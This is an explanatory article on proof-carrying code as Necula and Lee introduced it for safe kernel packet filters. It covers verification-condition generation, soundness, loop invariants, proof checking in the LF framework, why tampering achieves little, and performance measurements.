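# Proof-carrying code: trusting a program by checking its proof

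## The problem of running a stranger's program

Proof-carrying code is a method for running a program from a source that the computer system does not trust. The *code producer* supplies the program along with a formal proof that the program follows rules published by the *host*, the system that will run it. The host checks the proof before it runs the program. Necula and Lee (1996) introduced the method at Carnegie Mellon University in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, which won the best-paper award that year at OSDI, a conference on operating system design.

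### A filter inside the kernel

Proof-carrying code began with a small practical problem in network monitoring. Someone tracing a network fault usually wants to see only a few of the packets that reach a machine, such as those addressed to one port. Every packet first reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has unrestricted access to memory and devices. To pass a packet to an ordinary program, the kernel must copy it from kernel memory into the program's memory.

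The time spent copying accumulates. Packets can arrive a few microseconds apart, and most monitoring programs reject far more of them than they accept, as McCanne and Jacobson (1993) point out in *The BSD Packet Filter*. It is much faster to let the user place a small function, called a packet filter, inside the kernel, where it examines each packet in place and accepts or rejects it. McCanne and Jacobson's system took about 5 microseconds to reject an unwanted packet of any size, because it filtered packets in place. The facility in Sun's operating system copied each packet before filtering it, and took about 450 microseconds to reject a large one.

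The difficulty is that the filter runs inside the kernel. An ordinary program that writes to a wrong address damages only itself, because the hardware keeps it out of other programs' memory. The hardware does not confine a filter in the kernel this way, so a single bad write can corrupt the tables on which every other program depends. The user who wrote the filter may be careless or hostile, and the kernel cannot determine which.

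### What the earlier answers cost

One solution is to require a digital signature. The kernel accepts a filter only if a person or compiler on an approved list has signed it, and the filter then runs at full speed. Necula and Lee concede that checking a signature would probably take less time than checking a proof. They object that a signature establishes where the code came from but not how it behaves, so an unsafe program can carry a valid one. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula calls this a dependence on "personal authority". Trusted people make mistakes, the compilers they write have bugs, and occasionally a trusted person turns out to be malicious.

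McCanne and Jacobson used an interpreter. In their system, BPF, the user writes the filter in a restricted language for an imaginary machine, and a program in the kernel carries out the instructions one by one. If an instruction reaches outside the packet or a small area of scratch memory, the interpreter stops the filter and rejects the packet. eBPF, the present Linux facility for loading small programs into the kernel, descends from this design. Interpretation slows the handling of every packet, and Necula and Lee found BPF filters about ten times slower than their own. A kernel could compile the filter instead, but it would then have to contain a compiler, which is complicated and would delay the filter's start if it optimised heavily.

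Software fault isolation keeps the filter in native machine code, the instructions that the processor executes directly, but uses a tool to insert a check before each memory operation that could do harm. The overhead is small when only writes need checking and the code stays within one region of memory; Necula and Lee cite figures of up to 20% when reads need checking too and the code often crosses into other regions. To fit fault isolation to packet filters, they also had to assume that the kernel places each packet at the start of a 2,048-byte block and lets the filter read the whole block, however short the packet. They consider it a more serious disadvantage that the technique protects only memory. Operating systems give programs a *file descriptor*, a small integer that stands for an open file. A host may want to forbid a program from adding one to that integer to try to access someone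 else's file, but checks on memory addresses can't prevent this.

The last of the older answers is to use a safe programming language. SPIN, an experimental operating system of the time, accepted kernel extensions only in the safe part of a language called Modula-3, whose rules prevent stray memory accesses. But the host has to trust the compiler that translates Modula-3 into machine code, and everyone who writes an extension has to use that one language. Unnecessary bounds checks also slow the extensions down. Every Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long, so a filter that reads only within the first 64 bytes needs no bounds checks, but the programmer has no way in Modula-3 to tell the compiler about the minimum length, and the compiler leaves many of the checks in.

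### One proof, checked once

Necula and Lee moved the work to the code producer. Their host publishes a *safety policy*, a formal statement of what a program may do and under what conditions the host will call it. The producer supplies a proof that the program obeys the policy. The host checks the proof once, then runs the program as native code with no added checks.

The policy for packet filters lets a filter read only the packet and the scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. All the filter's jumps must go forward, which rules out loops and so guarantees that it finishes. It must leave certain processor registers alone, because the kernel needs them afterwards. In return, the host guarantees that it will pass the filter valid addresses, that the packet will be at least 64 bytes long, and that the scratch memory will not overlap the packet. The producer may rely on these guarantees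 in the proof.

Necula divides the life of such a program into three stages, starting with *certification*. The producer compiles the program, or writes it by hand in machine instructions, and then constructs a proof that a machine can check. This proof, with any annotations the host needs to follow it, is the *certificate*. Certification can be slow, but it happens only once and away from the host. The producer may use any tool, and a person can step in when the software gets stuck.

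The host performs *validation*. It computes a logical formula, the *verification condition*, from the machine code it has received. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The host computes the formula itself so that it doesn't have to trust the producer's word for what the certificate proves. It then runs a *proof checker*, a program that decides whether the certificate proves the formula. Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the certificate as an "explanation" of why the code is safe, and lists three things the host must establish: that the certificate follows the agreed rules of reasoning, concerns the policy the host wants to enforce, and matches the code that came with it.

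Because the host computes the formula itself, an attacker gains very little by tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will most likely change and the old proof will no longer fit. A damaged proof fails the check. An attacker could replace both code and proof with a matching pair, but the new program would also obey the policy, so the kernel would be no worse off. The user might be, since the substitute could be a safe filter that picks out the wrong packets. Signatures are still useful to a user who wants to be sure of receiving the filter they asked for.

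*Execution* is the last stage, and little remains to be said about it. The host runs the program as often as it likes.

So the host doesn't have to trust the producer, the producer's compiler, the software that found the proof or the network that delivered the file. An error in any of them leads either to a rejected certificate or to a program that is still safe. But the host must meet the conditions it published, because the proof covers only runs that begin under them. If a kernel calls a filter with a packet shorter than those conditions require, such as one of 40 bytes, the proof doesn't apply.

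### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each statement is either an allowed assumption or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. A typical rule lets us conclude Q from P and "if P then Q". The proof's validity does not depend on whether a reader finds it persuasive, and a machine can check each step by comparing symbols.

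Take a filter that reads the eight-byte word starting at offset 8 in the packet. Stripped of its notation, a proof that this read is safe could run as follows:

1. The packet is at least 64 bytes long. (The host guarantees this.)
2. A word is safe to read if its offset is zero or more, is a multiple of 8 and is less than the packet's length. (The host guarantees this too.)
3. 8 is less than 64. (Arithmetic.)
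4. 8 is less than the packet's length. (From 1 and 3.)
5. 8 is more than zero and is a multiple of 8. (Arithmetic.)
6. The word at offset 8 is safe to read. (From 2, 4 and 5.)

The six-line proof settles the question for every possible packet, which no amount of testing could do. Its first line is the fact that the Modula-3 compiler could not use.

A proof like this one is easy to find, but for longer programs, finding a proof is much harder than checking it. Suppose a firm has ten unpaid invoices, for $137, $214, $268, $305, $391, $422, $476, $533, $589 and $648, and receives an unexplained payment of $1,253. To find out whether any group of invoices adds up to exactly that amount, a clerk with no better method may have to try many of the 1,023 possible groups. If the customer writes "the second, the fifth and the tenth" on the payment slip, the clerk only has to add 214, 391 and 648. The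 clerk does not need to trust the customer or know how the customer found the answer. Each further invoice roughly doubles the number of groups to search but adds at most one number to the sum.

The gap between finding and checking is wider for proofs. The formulas in Necula and Lee's system belong to first-order logic, the standard formal language of "and", "if" and "for every", extended with the processor's arithmetic. No procedure can decide, for every such formula, whether a proof exists. Checking a proof avoids this problem because it only requires going through a finite list of steps. In the 1996 experiment, checking took milliseconds and finding a proof took several seconds. Necula writes that proof checking "is believed to be much easier than proof generation". The caution is reasonable, because a proof can in principle be exponentially larger than the program, and even a fast checker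 has to read all of it.

A producer who cannot find a proof can change the program instead. If the producer cannot prove that some address stays within bounds, they can add an instruction that tests the address at run time, which makes the proof easy. This slows the program only by the time the test takes. Necula and Lee never had to add such a test to their filters.

### Soundness and the trusted base

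All of this assumes that the rules of reasoning are sound. A set of rules is *sound* if every statement it can prove is true, and a proof checker is sound if every certificate it accepts proves its formula. Even a familiar rule of arithmetic can be unsound on a computer. In ordinary arithmetic, adding a number and then subtracting it gives back the starting value. The processor in the 1996 experiments works with 64-bit numbers and starts again from zero when a result reaches 2^64, so on that machine the rule holds only for starting values between 0 and 2^64 − 1. Necula and Lee therefore attach that condition to the rule.

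Without the condition, the schoolbook rule would lead to a contradiction. Starting from 2^64, adding zero and then subtracting zero in the machine's arithmetic gives 0. By the rule, the result would equal the starting number, so 0 = 2^64, which contradicts ordinary arithmetic. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a hostile producer could construct a valid-looking certificate for a program that wipes the kernel's memory.

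A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, but it may reject a safe program whose producer failed to find a valid one. Rejection is therefore not evidence that the program would have done harm.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. According to Necula, the host need trust only the soundness of its own policy and the implementation of a simple checking algorithm. The 1996 checker was about five pages of C, which makes the claim about the algorithm easy to believe. The policy is larger. Necula includes in it both the proof rules and the procedure that turns machine code into a verification condition. A mistake in that procedure would make the host check valid proofs of the wrong statement. The processor must also behave as the host's formal description of it assumes. The trusted base excludes everything on the producer's side, including the software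 that searches for proofs, which is the hardest part of the system to write.

Necula and Lee state the guarantee as a theorem about an idealised processor that halts instead of carrying out a forbidden memory access. If the verification condition has a proof and the host starts the program under the published conditions, then at every moment the program either has finished in a state that the policy accepts or can take its next step. It therefore never attempts a forbidden access, and a real processor without any of those checks will behave in the same way. Necula and Lee speak of "absolute certainty", which the theorem supports provided that the trusted base is correct. In that case, a program that passes the check obeys the stated policy, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason.

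## How a program becomes a statement to be proved

The procedure that turns machine instructions into a verification condition must produce a formula that is true only if the program is safe. If the formula were true for a program that writes to a forbidden address, a producer could supply a valid proof and the kernel would run the program.

In Necula and Lee's system, the designer of the host writes the safety policy in three parts:

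- a *verification-condition generator*, the procedure that computes the formula from the code;
- a set of axioms and proof rules, which the producer may use to prove the formula;
- a *precondition*, a formula describing the registers and memory at the moment when the host calls the program.

The policy's designer can add a *postcondition*, a formula that must be true when the program returns. A host may publish several policies, each for a different service. The method for computing the formula to be proved is much older than proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee took it from Robert Floyd, who described it in 1967 for programs drawn as flowcharts.

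### A machine that gets stuck

To settle what the generator should compute, Necula and Lee first define an *abstract machine*, an idealised version of the DEC Alpha processor that they used in their experiments. It has eleven registers, r0 to r10, and each holds a whole number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. It has no names for the registers that the kernel needs afterwards, so no program for this machine can change them. The symbol ⊕ stands for the processor's wrap-around addition and ⊖ for the matching subtraction:

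x ⊕ y = (x + y) mod 2^64

Necula and Lee treat all of memory as one more register, rm. The expression sel(rm, a) stands for the word at address a, and upd(rm, a, v) for the memory after writing v there. Under the rules connecting the two, reading address a from the updated memory gives v, and reading any other address gives whatever was there before.

The abstract machine differs from a real Alpha mainly in how it treats memory. Before it reads address a, it tests the condition rd(a), which means that the program may read a. Before it writes to address a, it tests wr(a), which means that the program may write to a. If a test fails, the machine has no next step and halts without reporting an error. A program is *safe* if it never halts this way when it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition.

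The real processor doesn't perform the abstract machine's tests, and doesn't need to if the producer has proved that they would all succeed. Necula and Lee left the cache, pipeline, timing and interrupts out of the abstract machine because a complete description of the processor would be too complicated to trust. Designers can also add other tests to the abstract machine, such as tests of resource use.

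### Working backwards from the end

The generator attaches to each instruction a formula, which is the condition that must be true just before the instruction if the rest of the run is to be safe. In the table below, F is the formula attached to the next instruction, s and d are registers, and n is a fixed number. F[d ← e] means F with the expression e in place of d. The symbol ∧ means "and", and P ⇒ Q means "if P then Q".

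| Instruction | What the abstract machine does | Formula just before it |
|---|---|---|
| ADDQ s, n, d | puts s ⊕ n in d | F[d ← s ⊕ n] |
| LDQ d, n(s) | tests rd(s ⊕ n), then loads the word at s ⊕ n into d | rd(s ⊕ n) ∧ F[d ← sel(rm, s ⊕ n)] |
| STQ s, n(d) | tests wr(d ⊕ n), then stores s at d ⊕ n | wr(d ⊕ n) ∧ F[rm ← upd(rm, d ⊕ n, s)] |
| BEQ s, L | jumps to L if s is 0, otherwise goes on | (s = 0 ⇒ the formula at L) ∧ (s ≠ 0 ⇒ F) |
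| RET | returns to the host | the postcondition |

Suppose the program is about to execute an addition that puts r0 ⊕ 8 in r1, and the instructions after that are safe only if wr(r1) is true. Then wr(r0 ⊕ 8) must be true now. The generator produces this condition by replacing r1 with r0 ⊕ 8, so it doesn't need the value of r0. Loads and stores work the same way, except that each also adds the test that the abstract machine would make.

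The generator starts at the last instruction because each instruction's formula depends on the instructions after it. A return has nothing after it, so its formula is the postcondition. The generator uses that formula to compute the one for the instruction before the return, and continues this way to the top of the program. If all jumps go forward, the generator has already computed the formula for a jump's target by the time it reaches the jump, so one pass is enough.

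The formula at the first instruction, call it VC, still mentions the registers. To get the verification condition for the whole program, the generator adds the precondition and requires the result to hold for every starting state:

for all values of the registers and memory, precondition ⇒ VC

### A table entry with a tag

Necula and Lee work through a small example. A kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user process, and an entry consists of two neighbouring eight-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code in the kernel to work on its own entry. The code may read both words and must never write to the tag. It may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not touch any other entry. The kernel promises to put the address of the tag in r0 before it calls the code, so the precondition is:

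```
r0 mod 2^64 = r0
∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8)
∧ (sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))
```

The top line states that r0 holds a valid register value. The middle line lets the program read the tag and the data word. The bottom line lets it write to the data word if the tag is not zero. No other address appears, so the producer cannot prove that any other access is safe. The policy does not restrict the final state, so the postcondition is "true".

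The user's program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it:

```
1  ADDQ r0, 8, r1     address of the data word in r1
2  LDQ  r0, 8(r0)     data word in r0
3  LDQ  r2, -8(r1)    tag in r2
4  ADDQ r0, 1, r0     add 1 to the data
5  BEQ  r2, line 7    skip the store if the tag is 0
6  STQ  r0, 0(r1)     write the data back
7  RET
```

The generator begins at line 7 and works up. With obvious simplifications, such as writing r1 for r1 ⊕ 0, it produces these formulas:

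| Line | Formula just before it |
|---|---|
| 7 | true |
| 6 | wr(r1) |
| 5 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 4 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 3 | rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 2 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 1 | rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)) |

The store at line 6 is safe only if r1 holds an address that the program may write to. Line 5 skips the store when r2 is 0, so before that line, the requirement applies only when r2 is not 0. Line 4 changes r0, which the formula doesn't mention, so the formula stays the same. Line 3 loads the tag into r2, so the generator replaces r2 with the word at r1 ⊖ 8 and adds the requirement that the program may read that word. Line 2 is also a load, so the generator adds a read requirement for it too. At line 1, the generator replaces r1 with r0 ⊕ 8 throughout the formula.

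The verification condition is then that, for every value of r0 and every state of memory, if the precondition is true, the formula at line 1 is also true. Necula and Lee call this condition the safety predicate.

Assume the precondition. It includes rd(r0 ⊕ 8), so the load at line 2 is safe. The load at line 3 needs rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8), whereas the precondition offers only rd(r0). To show that the two addresses are the same, the producer uses the restricted rule about adding a number and then subtracting it:

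x ⊕ y ⊖ y = x, provided that x mod 2^64 = x

By the precondition, r0 meets this condition, so r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0 and the load is safe. For the store, suppose the word at r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 is not zero. By the same equation, this word is the tag, so the precondition implies wr(r0 ⊕ 8), which the store requires.

The producer needs the top line of the precondition to apply the arithmetic rule, even though the line looks obvious because a register can't hold anything else. Without that line, the proof couldn't get past line 3.

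Necula and Lee made the program awkward on purpose. It loads the data word before checking whether it is needed, overwrites the address in r0, and then reads the tag using an address computed by subtracting from r1. Programmers and compilers write code like this to keep a processor busy. This doesn't make the proof much harder, because the generator replaces every intermediate value with the expression that produced it. A producer who used r3 instead of r1 throughout would get the same verification condition and could reuse the old proof.

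The generator in Necula's textbook chapter processes programs forwards. It gives each register a symbol for its unknown starting value and builds expressions from those symbols as it goes. On this program, with x as the starting value of r0, it would record x ⊕ 8 for r1 at line 1 and require proofs of rd(x ⊕ 8) at line 2 and rd(x ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) at line 3. At line 5 it would add the assumption that the tag is not zero, and at line 6 it would require a proof of wr(x ⊕ 8). The conditions to be proved are the same, in the order the program reaches them.

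### Deleting the test

Now suppose that the producer removes line 5, so the program always writes the data word back. The store still needs wr(r1), but no branch makes this conditional on the tag. The formula at line 1 becomes:

rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)

The producer can still prove that both loads are safe. But the precondition provides wr(r0 ⊕ 8) only when the tag is not zero, and nothing in the program now justifies assuming that.

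The new verification condition is false. A counterexample is an entry at address 4096 with a tag of 0, where the program may read addresses 4096 and 4104 but write to neither. The precondition is true of this state. Its last line has the form "if the tag is not zero, then ...", so with a tag of 0 it holds whatever follows "then". Yet wr(4104) is false. Sound rules never prove a false formula, so there is no proof for the producer's software to find, and no certificate for this program can pass.

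Even if the producer knows that the kernel has set this user's tag to 1 and that the test is unnecessary, the producer can't simply remove it. The verification condition covers every state that satisfies the precondition, including states this user will never encounter. The producer can keep the test or persuade the host's designer to publish a stronger precondition.

### Why a proof of the formula is enough

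Necula and Lee's Safety Theorem guarantees that if a program's verification condition has been proved and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, it never gets stuck, and the postcondition is true if it returns. They leave the proof to a technical report, but Necula's 1997 paper gives one for a similar machine. The proof's central idea is that throughout the run, the formula attached to the current instruction is true of the current state.

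At the start, the precondition is true. The verification condition is also true, because the rules are sound, and together they make the formula at line 1 true. After that the argument goes one instruction at a time:

- *Addition.* The formula before the instruction is the next formula with the new value already written in. If it is true before the instruction, the next formula is true afterwards.
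- *Load or store.* The formula includes the machine's own test, so the test succeeds and the machine can move. The rest of the formula carries over as it does for an addition.
- *Branch.* The formula covers both outcomes, and the part for the outcome that occurs becomes the formula at the next instruction.
- *Return.* The formula is the postcondition, so the postcondition is true.

By induction on the number of steps, the formula is true for as long as the program runs. For example, if the original program is given the entry at address 4096 with a tag of 0, then at line 5, r2 is 0 and r1 holds an address that the program may not write to. The formula there, r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1), is still true because r2 is 0, and the machine jumps to the return without executing the store.

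The argument uses the soundness of the proof rules only once, to conclude that a verification condition with a proof is true. The rest depends on the generator matching the abstract machine. In his textbook chapter, Necula proves the two parts separately, so a designer who adds a proof rule to the policy has to show only that the new rule is sound. The argument about the generator doesn't change.

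### Loops

The backward method fails when a program jumps backwards. To compute the formula at the top of a loop, the generator needs the formula at the bottom. But the bottom instruction jumps to the top, so its formula is the same one the generator has yet to compute. Writing out every round of the loop doesn't solve this, because the number of rounds usually depends on the input.

A *loop invariant* breaks the circle. This is a statement that is true each time the loop starts another round. Necula's 1997 example is a function, written by hand in fourteen machine instructions, that adds up a list. Each element of the list is either a whole number or a pair of whole numbers. The function is an extension to the run-time system of a compiler for the programming language Standard ML, and the policy is type safety: the function may read only addresses that the rules for lists, pairs and numbers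 make valid, and it must return an integer. The precondition is that one register holds a list. The loop invariant is:

the list register holds a list, and the total register holds an integer

The producer marks the top of the loop with the invariant. When the generator, working backwards, reaches the jump at the bottom of the loop, it uses the invariant as the formula for the top instead of going around the loop again. This divides the program into loop-free pieces, and the verification condition has one part for each.

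One part of the statement, which is easy to prove, covers entry into the loop. The function has just set the total to 0, so the producer must show that if the list register holds a list, then it holds a list and 0 is an integer.

The other part covers the loop itself and the way out. The producer assumes the invariant and nothing else. If the list is empty, the function returns the total, which is an integer by assumption, as the postcondition requires. Otherwise the function makes four or six reads, depending on whether the element is a number or a pair. The policy has a rule for a list that isn't empty: the program may read its two words, the first of which holds an element and the second the rest of the list. Similar rules cover the reads inside the element. At the bottom of the loop, the producer must prove the invariant again for the new values. The list register now holds the rest of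 the old list, which is a list by the same rule, and the new total is a sum of integers. (Necula ignores overflow here.)

The host doesn't have to trust the loop invariant, even though the producer supplies it. The verification condition uses the invariant as an assumption, but it also requires the producer to prove that the invariant holds on entry to the loop and after each iteration. Necula compares this to proof by induction.

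A badly chosen invariant can lead the host to reject a safe program, but not to accept an unsafe one. A hostile producer would be most tempted by the invariant "false", because anything follows from it, including that a loop which overwrites the whole kernel is safe. But the producer would also have to prove "false" on entry to the loop, and no sound rules allow that if even one state satisfies the precondition. A milder mistake is to claim that the total is 0 at the start of every round. This is true on entry, but the producer must also show that the total is still 0 after the function adds an element, which is false for most lists. The invariant "true" is easy to prove but useless, because it doesn't establish that the first read is safe. The host rejects the certificate in all three cases.

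Someone still has to find the right invariant, which Necula considers the main difficulty in certification. For type safety this is fairly easy. He uses as the invariant the types of all the registers whose values the program will still use. Other policies may require a person to write the invariants by hand, as Necula and Lee did for a routine that computes the checksum of a packet header. The routine has 39 instructions, eight of them in its main loop, and ran twice as fast as the C version in the kernel they used for comparison. The file the producer sends includes a table that matches the target of each backward jump with its invariant.

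Invariants can also help in code without loops. The rule for a branch includes the formulas for both outcomes. If the two paths meet again later, the formula for everything after the meeting point appears twice. Ten such branches in a row can produce 2^10 = 1,024 copies, so a proof can become exponentially larger than its program. Necula and Lee suggest placing an invariant at some of the meeting points, so that the generator starts afresh there. Necula later reported in a textbook chapter that the full formula for programs of millions of instructions often took up hundreds of megabytes. A more efficient generator passes each requirement to the checker immediately and discards it after the check.

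### If it terminates

Necula's theorem for programs with loops guarantees that the program reads only valid addresses and, *if it terminates*, ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition. The theorem doesn't guarantee termination. In the textbook version, the run makes progress "either forever, or until it reaches a return instruction".

The list-summing function could run forever. Under the textbook's definition, a cell whose second word points back to the cell itself counts as a list. Given such a list, the function would loop forever, even though it would read only addresses it is allowed to read.

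This matters more when the policy depends on its postcondition. Necula and Lee suggest a variation on their table example in which the tag is a lock. The program must acquire the lock before it writes the data word, and the postcondition requires it to release the lock before it returns. A program that acquires the lock and then loops forever satisfies this policy because it never returns, but anyone else who needs the entry waits indefinitely. To prevent this, the host's policy must require termination, as the packet-filter policy does by forbidding backward jumps.

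### Why the host computes the formula

The producer also runs the generator, because it needs the verification condition in order to prove it. The host still generates the formula itself, since accepting the producer's copy along with the proof would save some work but destroy the guarantee.

The host must generate the verification condition itself, from the instructions it is about to execute. The checker establishes only that a proof proves a formula, and the generator is the only link between the formula and the code. As Felty (2002) puts it in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Code*, the generator ensures that the proof "really is a proof about the code that is executed". Suppose that a producer sends the six-line program without the tag test, but supplies the verification condition and proof of the original seven-line program. If the host relied on the supplied formula, the checker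 would accept the proof, and the kernel would run code that the formula doesn't describe. An attacker could also send the formula "true" with a one-line proof. When the host runs the generator on the six-line program, it gets wr(r0 ⊕ 8) with no condition attached, which the supplied proof doesn't prove.

The host can accept an invariant from the producer because a false invariant would leave the producer with a false statement to prove. But if the producer gave a false description of what the program does, the statement it had to prove could still be true.

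The host must therefore trust its generator completely. If the designer left the wr test out of the rule for stores, the program without the tag test would have the verification condition precondition ⇒ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8). The producer could prove this, and even a correct checker would accept the proof. Later researchers tried to reduce this risk. Nipkow, Klein and Nanz worked on a generator with a machine-checked proof of soundness, and Necula and Schneck moved most of the generator out of the trusted base in *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators* (2003).

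## How the proof is made, written down and checked

After computing the verification condition, the host checks whether the producer's certificate proves it. A checker with separate code for each proof rule would grow with the number of rules, as Necula points out in his textbook chapter, and every new logic would need a new checker. The policy for Java's type system alone has about 150 rules.

Necula and Lee write their proofs in LF, the Edinburgh Logical Framework. LF is a small typed language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin designed for describing logics. In LF, a formula becomes a type, and a proof of the formula becomes an object of that type. The host checks the proof by checking that the object has that type.

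### Proofs as typed objects

A type describes what kind of thing an expression stands for. Suppose a programming language has a function `length` of type list → number. The language's type checker accepts `length` applied to a list and rejects `length` applied to a number. It only compares the type the function takes with the type of the argument, so it never runs the function.

To describe a logic in LF, the host first declares a type `o` for formulas and a constant for each connective:

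```
and  : o → o → o
impl : o → o → o
```

Both constants take two formulas and produce a third. In this notation, F ⇒ (F ∧ F) is `impl F (and F F)`.

The host then declares a type of proofs for every formula:

```
pf : o → Type
```

An object of type `pf F` is a proof of F. Because the type contains the formula, a proof of F and a proof of G have different types. Logicians call types that contain values *dependent types*, and most programming languages don't have them.

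Each proof rule also becomes a constant. These are the rules for proving an "and" and an "if ... then":

```
andi : Πp:o. Πr:o. pf p → pf r → pf (and p r)
impi : Πp:o. Πr:o. (pf p → pf r) → pf (impl p r)
```

Πp:o means "for any formula p". The constant `andi` takes two formulas and a proof of each, and produces a proof of "p and r". To prove "if p then r", we assume p and derive r from it. LF represents this derivation as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of r. The constant `impi` takes such a function and produces a proof of "if p then r".

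The formula F ⇒ (F ∧ F) has a proof of two steps. Assume F, and conclude F ∧ F by using the assumption twice. Then drop the assumption and conclude F ⇒ (F ∧ F). In LF the proof is:

```
impi F (and F F) (λx:pf F. andi F F x x)
```

The part that begins with λ is a function, and its argument x stands for any proof of F. The checker works out the types from the inside:

| Part of the proof | Its type |
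|---|---|
| x | pf F |
| andi F F x x | pf (and F F) |
| λx:pf F. andi F F x x | pf F → pf (and F F) |
| the whole proof | pf (impl F (and F F)) |

The last line is the type for the formula we wanted to prove, so the proof is valid.

If a producer takes an invalid step, the types don't match. To prove F ⇒ (F ∧ G), a producer might try `andi F G x x`. But `andi F G` needs a proof of G in the last position, and x has type `pf F`. The producer also can't use the assumption elsewhere in the proof, because x has no meaning outside its function. A checker written from scratch would need special code to enforce that restriction.

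Necula states the link between LF and ordinary proofs as an *adequacy theorem*, which he derives from results of Harper, Honsell and Plotkin. It has two halves:

- If F has a proof in the host's logic, then some LF object of type `pf F` represents that proof.
- If a closed LF object has type `pf F`, then F has a proof in the host's logic.

An object is "closed" if every variable in it is bound by a λ, so no assumption is left over. The host relies on the second half of the theorem, by which the verification condition VC has a proof if the certificate has type `pf VC`. The host's rules are sound, so VC is then true and the program obeys the policy. The producer knows from the first half that any valid proof can be written in LF.

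The theorem would hold even if the host's rules were unsound. If the host declared a constant of type `Πp:o. pf p`, every formula would have a proof that the type checker would accept.

### One checker for many policies

Everything specific to "and", "if" or memory is in the list of declared constants, called a *signature* in LF, and none of it is in the checker's own code. To check proofs in a different logic, the host gives the same type checker a different signature.

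In 1997, Necula reused the packet-filter checker for the Standard ML function that adds up a list, changing only the signature. Necula and Lee also used it to check software fault isolation. They inserted the run-time checks that fault isolation requires into their packet filters, then proved the resulting code safe under a precondition that lets a filter read anywhere in the packet's 2,048-byte block. A host that uses fault isolation normally needs a special program to confirm that the producer inserted the checks correctly, but here the LF checker confirmed it with a few extra rules.

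Type checking in LF always finishes, but in the worst case it takes exponential time, because the checker may have to simplify two types before comparing them. Necula's 1997 checker avoids this by accepting only a restricted form of LF, which can still express the logics he needed. With his signature, the checker has to simplify types for only one rule, the one that applies a "for all" statement to a particular case.

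People still have to check that the signature is right. Necula thinks reading it is usually enough. This is plausible for a rule like `andi` but less so for 150 rules about Java objects. In 1997 he admitted that he had chosen his rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and had added more as he needed them. An unsound rule was later found in a Java system's policy.

### What tampering can achieve

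An attacker gains little by altering a file in transit, because the host computes the formula itself. The seven-line program that adds 1 to a data word illustrates this.

Suppose the attacker changes only the code. Line 6 stores the new data at the address in r1, and changing its offset from 0 to −8 would make the program overwrite the tag. The host computes the verification condition from the altered code, so the new condition requires wr(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) where the old one required wr(r0 ⊕ 8). The certificate still has the type of the old formula, so the host rejects it.

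Some changes to the code do not change the verification condition. If the attacker makes line 4 add 100 to the data instead of 1, every formula stays the same, because the program never uses the result as an address. The old proof still passes, and the altered program still obeys the policy, which lets it write any value to its own data word.

If the attacker changes only the proof, the altered proof may have no type, or it may have the type of some other formula. The host rejects it in both cases. If it is instead a different proof of the same formula, the host accepts it and runs the original program, which is still safe.

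An attacker who changes both the code and the proof is in the same position as any other producer. The new proof passes only if it proves the condition for the new code, including any loop invariant the attacker has altered.

Necula and Lee call their files "tamper-proof" in the sense that the host will reject any altered program that violates the policy. Tampering can still break a program or change what it computes.

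### The packet-filter measurements

Necula and Lee tested the method on four packet filters, which they wrote by hand in Alpha machine instructions:

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
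| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

Machines on a local network use the ARP protocol to find each other's hardware addresses. The file contains the code, the proof and a table that the host needs to rebuild the LF object. The proof is about three times as large as the code, and the table takes up about a third of the file. Necula and Lee expected the table's share to shrink in larger proofs, because its size depends on how many different rules a proof uses.

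They ran the filters on a DEC Alpha workstation with a 175-MHz processor, using a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy Ethernet network at Carnegie Mellon. For comparison, they prepared equivalent filters for the BPF interpreter, for software fault isolation and in the safe part of Modula-3. The proof-carrying filters had the shortest running time per packet but the longest start-up time, because the host has to check the proof first. For Filter 4, Necula and Lee worked out how many packets the host must process before the faster filter makes up for this delay:

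| Alternative | Speed of the proof-carrying filters | Packets needed to repay the check (Filter 4) |
|---|---|---|
| BPF interpreter | about 10 times as fast | 1,200 |
| Modula-3 | about twice as fast | 10,500 |
| Software fault isolation | about 25% faster | 28,000 |

Checking Filter 4 takes 1,710 microseconds. The filter then saves about 1.4 microseconds per packet compared with BPF, so it recovers the checking time after about 1,200 packets. Compared with fault isolation, it saves only about 0.06 microseconds per packet. The network carried around 1,000 packets a second when Necula and Lee made the recording. At that rate, the filter recovers the checking time in about one second against BPF and 28 seconds against fault isolation. The delay would hardly matter for a monitoring program that runs for hours, but fault isolation might be better for a filter that the user replaces every few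 seconds.

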